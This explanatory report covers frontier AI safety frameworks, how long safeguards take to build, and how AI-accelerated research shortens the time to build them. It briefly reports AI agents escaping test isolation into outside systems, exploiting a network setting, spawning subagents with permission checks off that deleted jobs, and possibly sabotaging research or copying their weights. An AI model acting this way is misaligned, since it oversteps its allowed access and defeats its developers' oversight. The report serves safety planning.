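# Preparing safeguards for the next AI capability level when AI speeds up AI research

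## What must be ready, and by when

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are the best known, train models at or near the limit of current AI capability. Most of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that describes the levels of ability that would make a model dangerous and the protection the company wants in place at each level. That protection can take months or years to build. Meanwhile, the models keep improving, and they now do part of the research that improves them, so a company may have less time than it planned.

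### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gives an early official description, in which a company sets its risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific measures at each one, and is prepared to pause if the measures are not in place. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, describes the original principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, stricter safeguards apply.

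By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found that all twelve frameworks include measures for models in use and eleven include protection against theft, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. The last figure is now too high, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI.

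A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives real help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what the same novice could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, and include practical matters such as fixing a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. The threshold above High is "Critical". OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, on September 1, 2026, that its model Astra had become the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems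 and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

It is often hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Google sets alert thresholds, which flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google may test more often or move the alert if progress is fast enough to use up the "safety buffer" between the alert and the critical level. Companies therefore partly decide when a model counts as having reached a threshold.

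The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates two questions: whether a model could enable extreme harm with no added protection, and whether the same model, with its safeguards working, is safe enough to deploy or train further. Reaching a threshold leaves the second question open. A safeguard is ready when it supports a "yes" to that question, so someone must have tested it as well as built it.

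Google's framework divides the safeguards most clearly. Security safeguards protect the model, chiefly its weights, against theft, tampering or escape. The weights are the very long list of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. One security safeguard is access management, which means the developer controls which people and programs can reach the weights.

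Deployment safeguards deal with harmful use of a deployed model and harmful behaviour by the model itself. For example, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that check what users send to a model and what the model produces, and block content that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The classifiers are part of ASL-3, a set of safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025.

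### Why the safeguards come first

Classifiers, account checks and monitoring mostly run on the developer's own systems, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model without them. The developer cannot recall the copy, switch it off or repair it, and upgrading security after the theft does not help. Deployment safeguards therefore depend on security being in place before a theft. OpenAI uses a related idea to choose which dangers to track. It lists a category of risk only if, among other things, the harm would be immediate or would have no feasible remedy.

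The other reason to prepare safeguards early is that a model can be dangerous before the company releases it. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that tests just before release come too late to catch a model misbehaving in training or in internal use. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers while the public does not know it exists. METR compared AI development to work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before anyone deploys a product.

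The argument was largely a forecast when METR made it. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model that the company did not plan to release broke out of its isolation during an internal test and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the case and OpenAI's reasons for controlling research more tightly since then. By OpenAI's reasoning, a model can be riskier before release than after it. Models under research have not finished their safety training, and researchers run them in larger groups than customers normally do. OpenAI's example is a team of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A training run also involves vast numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

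One fair objection to building safeguards early is that a company may not yet know what to build. Google allows itself to wait until a model reaches the relevant capability level, then choose specific measures based on the threats at that time. Anthropic left its later safety levels largely undefined for a similar reason. The objection is strongest for deployment safeguards, because a classifier has to fit the particular misuse that a model makes possible. It is much weaker for security, because protection against theft is useful whatever the next model is good at. Google also notes that such protection helps against both misuse and misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend).

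### Three deadlines

"In advance" can mean several different dates. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Each stage suggests a different deadline for having safeguards ready.

The earliest deadline falls before training continues. A model gains abilities gradually during training, and the developer can test saved versions along the way. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company presented this as a standard to build towards, with a framework still in preparation.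 Isolation and monitoring are the most important safeguards at this point. On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI found a faulty network setting and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, 日本時事新聞 reports, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours later.

A later deadline comes before internal use, when employees start giving the model real work. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can access the internet, the staff's Slack messages, and the company's source code and infrastructure. Because the model is no longer isolated, the company relies more on tests of the model's behaviour, classifiers and monitoring.

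The last safeguards must be ready before the model is released. After release, the developer also has to deal with outsiders who try to misuse the model, and with far more users and kinds of use than its own staff could provide.

Each safeguard has its own deadline, so the same model can face more than one of these deadlines. Google asks for deployment safeguards against misuse only before external release. For a model that could automate machine-learning research, it also asks for deployment safeguards before high-risk internal use. It considers security even for further development. OpenAI broadly wants misuse safeguards before it releases a model at the High capability level, and safeguards during development at the Critical level.

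The time available depends heavily on the choice of deadline. Suppose a developer starts work on a safeguard on January 1 and needs six months to finish it. On April 1, tests show that a model in training has reached the threshold. Staff are due to start using the model on June 1, and the public on September 1.

| Deadline | Date | Time available | A six-month safeguard is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training continues | April 1 | 3 months | 3 months late |
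| Before internal use | June 1 | 5 months | 1 month late |
| Before release | September 1 | 8 months | 2 months early |

The model, the team and the safeguard are the same in every row. A company that recognises only the release deadline would think it was two months ahead of schedule, even though it had a model above the threshold on its own computers without the safeguard from April to the end of June.

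### Lead time, window and slack

Three quantities are enough to describe the problem. The *lead time* of a safeguard is the time from starting work on it to having it tested and in force everywhere it is needed. A classifier that works in the laboratory but covers only one of a company's products is still unfinished by this definition. The *window* is the time between reaching one capability threshold and reaching the next. The *slack* is the window minus the lead time. For a safeguard that takes nine months:

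- Window of 12 months: slack = 12 − 9 = 3 months.
- Window of 6 months: slack = 6 − 9 = −3 months.

If the window is 12 months, the developer can wait three months after reaching the earlier threshold and still finish on time. If the window is 6 months, it has to start three months before reaching that threshold, when its models are still two thresholds away from needing the safeguard and spending money on it is hardest to justify.

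The window ends on the day a model reaches the next threshold, so slack measures readiness for the earliest deadline, which must be met before training continues. If a safeguard is needed only at release, the developer can add the time between reaching the threshold and releasing the model. In the calendar above, that adds five months, which turns a slack of −3 months into a margin of 2 months. The extra time helps only with safeguards against outside users, because a thief who can get into the company's computers can steal the model before its release.

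A safeguard's lead time is separate from a company's competitive lead, which is how far its models are ahead of its nearest rival's. Williams and Freund mean a competitive lead when they write that Anthropic will now adopt certain stronger measures only if other companies do so or if it has "a clear lead". A competitive lead doesn't make a safeguard quicker to build, but it can let a company delay a model without falling behind. If a safeguard is three months late and the nearest rival is five months behind, the company can hold its model back until the safeguard is finished and still be two months ahead. If the rival is one month behind and does not wait, the same delay leaves the company two months behind. Anthropic gives this outcome as its reason for no longer promising to pause.

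### What changes when AI does the research

AI research automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that improves AI. It ranges from models that write code for human researchers to systems that choose, run and interpret experiments by themselves. Developers treat it as a dangerous capability in its own right and define their thresholds for it by how fast AI progresses. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes advancing by one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI warns that new capabilities and risks could then emerge faster than it could identify and deal with them under its present oversight.

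In the example, doubling the pace of progress shortens the window from 12 months to 6. A fivefold speed-up that lasted throughout would shorten it to about ten weeks. The safeguard would still take nine months unless AI also sped up work on it, and how much AI can do that depends on the safeguard. Much of the work on a classifier is programming and testing, which AI can do. Other work waits on people, laboratories or governments. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with biological work, and reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company also points to SL5, the highest of five levels of weight security defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would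 take help from the national security community. A developer's faster research has little effect on that community's timetable.

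## Estimating how long safeguards take to build

Developers rarely publish when they started and finished building a safeguard. Most of the usable dates come from Anthropic, and even there it is debatable what counts as the start or the finish. Splitting the work into steps helps because a company can shorten or overlap some steps but can do very little to speed up others.

### The steps and their order

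Building a new safeguard can take five steps. The developer first specifies what the safeguard must stop and how reliably. If nobody knows how to meet that specification yet, researchers look for a method. Engineers then build a version that works in daily use, and testers try to get past it. Finally, the developer extends the safeguard to every product, internal tool and outside partner through which people can reach the model.

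Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons needed all five. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first consulted biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, who advised that a model would mostly help an attacker through slow processes that need many exchanges. The classifiers therefore had to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing prompts that reliably get past all of a model's protections and so allow sustained help. They did not have to hide single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

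The company then wrote down which uses it prohibits, which are acceptable but close to dangerous, and which are clearly harmless. It generated artificial conversations of each kind and used them to train classifiers, language models that block the harmful ones. Red-teamers attacked the classifiers throughout the research to find weaknesses. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report.

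The order of the steps is only partly fixed. Testers need a specification to judge whether the safeguard has passed and a working version to attack, but they do not need the dangerous model. Anthropic ran its first bounty with the new classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4, using them to protect Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that did not require them. A company can also start listing every way to access its models on the first day, because the list does not depend on how the classifier works.

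Some safeguards need little or no research. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, and many of them copy what other careful companies do, such as requiring a second person to approve any access to the weights. Anthropic describes its limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights as more experimental. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit would make copying them out take so long that staff would probably notice. When Anthropic announced ASL-3, this control was still preliminary, and the company expected to reach a low enough limit only "over time".

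An invented example shows how the steps add up. Suppose a classifier needs one month to specify, three to research, two to build, two to test and three to extend:

- Each step waits for the one before: 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 11 months.
- Staff list every route to the model during the research, which cuts the extension to one month: 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 months.
- Testers then find a serious hole, which takes a month to repair and a month to retest: 9 + 2 = 11 months.

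A safety level such as ASL-3 requires several safeguards that different teams build at the same time, so preparing for it takes as long as the slowest safeguard. If a classifier takes nine months and a new kind of chip takes 36, the lead time is 36 months, and hiring more people for the classifier will not shorten it.

### ASL-3: seven months or twenty

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which described ASL-3, took effect on September 19, 2023. The company published detailed plans for the ASL-3 safeguards on October 15, 2024, and activated them in May 2025, 20 months after the first description and seven months after the detailed plans.

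The lead time is likely between seven and twenty months. Seven months is too short, because Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its teams were already building the deployment safeguards and that many of the security measures were in place. Twenty months is probably too long, because a policy can describe safeguards before engineers start work on them. Narrowing the range would require knowing when engineering work began.

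The safeguards Anthropic built closely resemble its plan. In October 2024 it planned four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for quickly finding and fixing jailbreaks. All four appear in the activation report.

However, Anthropic did change the security requirement. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or any employee controlled by a foreign state. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but insiders already have some of the access that other attackers have to gain. If a company narrows a requirement just before meeting it, the lead time it records will be shorter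 than the time the original requirement would have taken.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution. A model reaches the relevant threshold if it gives significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific background. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was well below this threshold but had improved on some of the biological tests. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model whatever the tests showed. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tested before. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 at release and could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. The company wanted the protections ready before a model needed them. It also expected the first version to need repairs and wanted to start on them early.

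If Anthropic had waited for proof that a model had crossed the threshold before building safeguards, the dangerous model would have existed without them for as long as it took to get the proof and then build them.

Some work was unfinished at activation. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Security staff were still reducing the number of exceptions to the new controls and ways around them. Employees in security and related roles made up 5.2% of the company's staff, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected to need.

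### Active, but not everywhere

The extension step can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic activated the classifiers, until April 2026.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' checks were too weak to keep out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a record of the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged.

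Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on the platforms during those months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Staff checked the red-teaming transcripts least. Subtraction leaves about 378 of these, and staff read 30, chosen at random. This is a weakness in the review because, as Anthropic acknowledges, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's conversations would then have looked like ordinary red-teaming. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

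The gap makes a large difference to the estimate. Counting from the detailed plans of October 2024, the classifiers took seven months if they were finished at activation, and 18 months if they were finished only when they also covered the contractors. With a window of 12 months:

- Finished at activation: slack = 12 − 7 = 5 months.
- Finished when contractors were covered: slack = 12 − 18 = −6 months.

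The extra 11 months went by mostly because nobody knew that the setting was wrong. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Changing a setting is usually quick, so more engineers would not have helped much. Listing every route to the model and sending a forbidden test question down each one probably would have. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it does not know about, so April 2026 is the earliest date the classifiers could have been in force everywhere.

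Other safeguards reached only part of the company's systems. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, lists how much of the staff's AI use the company monitors. One monitor checks all output from the most common agent tools. Another, which also covers people's requests, checks 25% of the more consequential actions by coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools.

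In one incident, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. People discovered the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. By August 31, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

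### What an emergency effort can do

Companies can build safeguards much faster when they pause other work. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and employees were running autonomous agents on a scale that the old access controls did not suit. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left their training work to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

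That is about two or three months. In that time Anthropic cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and retired old infrastructure. Security engineers already know how to do these things, so the work needed little or no research. The same speed can't be assumed for an unfamiliar safeguard, or for a period when the product teams are busy with their own work. It is also unclear what counted as finished, since Anthropic does not say what the criteria were or how many teams took longer.

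The effort also did not properly cover evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems during tests. The company had removed the models' safeguards against cyberattacks for testing, and someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open in an outside evaluator's environment.

The response shows that a narrow safeguard can be built quickly. Within about a month, Anthropic built a classifier that detects an attempt to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company paused its own cyber evaluations while it put this and other measures in place, so the engineers did not have to keep the tests running as they worked. It also adapted the classifier for reinforcement learning, but at the end of August some high-risk training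 environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a newer version of the classifier.

Human review can take up much of the schedule. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to decide what to do with each one that the automatic checks flagged. The company froze all changes for roughly a month in April, rebuilt the review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms later, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

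The spring effort was part of a longer job. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a target of July 1, 2027 for a broad improvement in security, which it defines as achieving "a strong majority" of the items on a list. That allows 15 months from April 2026. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of datacentres and the security of the platforms that run in them, because it is building more datacentres of its own. Each new site is another place to protect, which lengthens the extension step. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before the target date.

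### Isolated networks and the highest security levels

For stronger security than ASL-3, the usual yardstick is RAND's set of five levels, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024):

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
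| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

The study covers 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company of one of the study's co-authors.

Developers do not announce which security level (SL) they have reached. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who works on standards for SL5, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 safeguards would stop a state that specifically targets the company. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using newly discovered flaws.

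Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most specific time estimate for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft by a non-profit task force that includes security staff from several AI companies. They assume an attacker with about 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. They intend SL5 mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research, because its models would then be worth stealing for what they could invent.

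The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The six months apply only to a company that has already prepared. Preparation would take 22 months from the draft's publication in March 2026 if it finished at the start of 2028, and 45 months if it finished at the end of 2029.

Buildings and chips account for much of that time. SL5 needs facilities built to the US government's standards for rooms that hold secrets, with controlled entrances and shielding against radio signals that could leak information. It also needs AI chips that keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, even if an attacker controls the computer around it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on that computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips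 are not designed to resist physical attack. New security features take chipmakers years to develop, and an AI company can influence a chip only while its maker is still planning the design, so the early steps of this safeguard depend on the chipmaker's schedule.

The dates also depend on open questions being resolved favourably, so 2028 or 2029 is better understood as a target than a forecast. Private companies may not be able to vet their staff well enough without the government's help. Reliably detecting malicious material in training data needs research breakthroughs that may not come. Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against a determined state. If so, large data transfers would have to be made on encrypted physical media, and training one model across several sites might become impractical.

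Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to do the work, covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The aim is similarly to give the United States the option of SL5 in case it becomes strategically important. The programme would probably shorten the parts of the work that depend on government, such as vetting.

Protecting the weights would still leave a company's research methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for these methods and identifies 44 ways to attack them. A spy can learn some methods from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this because they depend on the stolen files being as large as the weights.

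The SL5 design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world, and Anthropic has started to find out what working on one would involve. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company proposed a very small mock-up of its work under extreme security in February 2026, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. In April it gave itself until May 15 to list the components it would need and estimate their cost and timing.

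On May 5 it moved that deadline to September 30 because it had put the staff on the general hardening effort. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. Different safeguards can need the same engineers, which in this case delayed one project by four and a half months. If a company estimates each project as though the whole team were available for it, the combined schedule will be too short.

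By October Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity its staff would lose. It had also studied the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it needed, and begun adding them to its real systems. It had done little on physical security because it had prioritized other work. The company plans to use isolated environments soon for inference (running finished models to produce answers), but it announced no similar plan for training or research.

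The prototype took about seven months from the first proposal, but it mostly belongs to the research step. It shows that Anthropic can run some of its work in isolation. It does not resolve the doubts raised in May, which were about isolating the real networks. The company did not publish the productivity loss it measured or a new date for full isolation.

### Using the dates

A developer can estimate how long its own safeguard will take by starting from the most similar case and adjusting for the differences. The published cases were probably faster than average, because Anthropic chose which projects to describe and a project that a company quietly drops has no finish date. Some projects do finish early. Anthropic, for example, finished its automated red-teaming almost three months ahead of its target date. The table separates completed work from targets because a target shows only how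 long someone hopes the work will take.

| Safeguard | Start | Finish | Elapsed time | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, from first description | September 2023 | May 2025 | 20 months | Firm dates, but engineering probably began later |
| ASL-3, from detailed plans | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 months | Firm dates, but building had already begun |
| ASL-3 classifiers, including contractors | October 2024 | April 2026 at the earliest | At least 18 months | Good; most of the extra time went by before anyone noticed the gap |
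| Security hardening, first effort | Early April 2026 | Early summer 2026 | 2–3 months | Fair; vague finish, "most teams" only, other work stopped |
| Classifier for escapes from test environments | Around the end of July 2026 | By August 31, 2026 | About 1 month | Fair; a preliminary version, with tests paused |
| Isolated networks, prototype only | February 2026 | September 2026 | 7 months | Fair; small scale, little physical security |
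| Broad security improvement | April 2026 | July 2027 (target) | 15 months | Weak; a target, and the list of work has grown |
| Preparation for SL5 | March 2026 | 2028 or 2029 (target) | 22–45 months | Weak; depends on chipmakers, research and perhaps government |
| Switching on SL5 after preparation | Date of decision | Six months later (target) | 6 months | Very weak; no AI company has done it |

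## Estimating how much faster AI research shortens the window

A developer that expects a safeguard to take nine months also needs to know whether it has that long. It can estimate the window from the distance between two capability thresholds and how fast its models cover that distance. Automating AI research increases their speed, and may keep increasing it during the window.

### From a gap to a number of months

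If a developer can measure its models' ability on a numerical scale and that ability rises at a constant rate, the window is G/r, where G is the gap between two thresholds and r is the rate of progress. A 12-point gap takes 12 months to cross at one point a month and six months at two points a month.

If the rate rises during the window, G/r gives too long an answer. A simple assumption is that the rate grows exponentially. It starts at r₀ and after a time t it is r₀e^(gt), where g says how quickly it grows. The total progress by time T is then r₀(e^(gT) − 1)/g. The window ends when this total equals G, which gives:

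T = ln(1 + gG/r₀) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When g is very small, the formula gives almost the same answer as G/r₀.

For example, suppose the thresholds are equally far apart, each gap would take 12 months to cross at today's rate, and the rate doubles every year. If we measure time in years, G/r₀ is 1 and g is ln 2, or about 0.693.

- One gap: ln(1 + 0.693)/0.693 = 0.760 years, so the first window is 9.12 months.
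- Two gaps: ln(1 + 1.386)/0.693 = 1.255 years = 15.06 months, so the second window is 15.06 − 9.12 = 5.94 months.
- Three gaps: ln(1 + 2.079)/0.693 = 1.623 years = 19.47 months, so the third window is 19.47 − 15.06 = 4.41 months.

A safeguard with a nine-month lead time would fit into the first window with a few days to spare. It would miss the second by about three months and the third by more than four and a half. The results for other growth rates are:

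| Growth in the rate of progress | First window | Second window | Third window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Doubles every two years | 10.3 months | 7.9 months | 6.4 months |
| Doubles every year | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 4.4 months |
| Doubles every six months | 7.5 months | 4.0 months | 2.7 months |

A mistake about the growth rate affects the estimate of the first window less than estimates of later ones. Doubling every six months instead of every two years shortens the first window by about a quarter and the third by more than half. Safeguards for distant thresholds are therefore the hardest to schedule, and they include the ones that take longest to build.

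The equal gaps are an assumption, since developers describe their thresholds in words and the thresholds may not be evenly spaced. If the second gap were twice as large as the first, the second window would last 10.4 months, longer than the first, even though the rate kept doubling every year. If the second gap were half as large as the first, the second window would last 3.2 months.

### What "twice as fast" means

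Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, defines double the rate of progress as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power for training and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give a ninefold "effective scale-up", roughly equivalent to training with nine times as much computing power and the old algorithms.

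At the ordinary rate of 9-fold a year, two years of progress amount to an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), so progress at double the rate means 81-fold in one year. If the next threshold requires an 81-fold scale-up, it is 24 months away at the ordinary rate and 12 months away at double the rate. An easy mistake is to double the yearly factor to 18, which would put the threshold about 18 months away.

Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. One reason is that AI speeds up work on algorithms but not the growth of computing power. If computing power still triples in a year, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

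Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that model, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Using Anthropic's example year, if researchers work L times as fast and nothing else changes, overall progress is (1 + √L)/2 times as fast:

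- Researchers twice as fast: progress is 1.2 times as fast, and a 12-month window becomes 9.9 months.
- Researchers four times as fast: progress is 1.5 times as fast, and the window becomes 8 months.
- Researchers nine times as fast: progress is twice as fast, and the window becomes 6 months.

Counting code exaggerates the effect even more. The typical engineer at Anthropic produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). But coding is only part of the job, according to a note from METR (2026). If researchers used to spend half their time on it, eight times as much code would mean about 2.8 times the research output under a standard model. By the formula above, that speeds up progress by only about a third. The true gain could be larger, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding.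 People at METR also disagree about the note's assumptions.

Estimates differ on how much labour matters compared with computing power. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a staff survey in which respondents estimated that they were about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic concluded that overall progress was less than twice as fast, which fits the 1.5 in the list. But it also estimated that doubling the speed of progress through higher productivity would take roughly ten times the observed gain, or about 40-fold, whereas in Cotra's model a ninefold gain is enough at the start.

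Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff that they now work about 12 times as fast with the company's internal models. In her model, that speedup makes AI progress 2.2 times as fast and shortens a 12-month window to 5.4 months. If doubling the pace of progress instead takes a 40-fold speedup, the same 12-fold speedup makes progress about 1.5 times as fast and shortens the window to nearly eight months. The reported speedup may also be too high, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

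Even a large gain in productivity may not sustain the faster pace of progress. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and at double speed they run out of them sooner. A company used to partly offset this by hiring, but it cannot hire much faster than before, so the help from AI has to keep growing. Cotra therefore thinks the gain needed today, after several months of faster progress, may be about tenfold. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes. Ten times as many staff would achieve less, because a team of ten does less than ten times the useful work of one person.

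### Measurements of the pace

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long experts take on various tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. In January, METR (2026) described the original trend, from 2019 to 2025, as a doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

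If a threshold required a time horizon eight times as long, models would need three doublings to reach it. That would take 21 months at the old pace and 12 months at the new one. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, and the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. In January, METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

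The new tests include work that calls for judgement, where models do worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the staff who scored them found none useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to research next is similar work, and reinforcement learning is hard to apply to it because nobody can quickly check the answers.

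In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to older results and checking which best predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It found none in the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, but the data for that measure covered only about a year before the suspected change.

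The best fit in the three measures was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Straight lines mean constant rates, which favours using G/r with a new, higher r. The exponential formula could still be right, because several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted the results well. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

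Anthropic has more direct evidence about its own research, but at first it focused on whether AI could do all of that research. Its February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but criticised the argument, partly because it left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A model can shorten the window by making researchers faster, even if it can't replace any of them. Only one of the 18 employees Anthropic asked about Mythos Preview in April thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, yet staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity.

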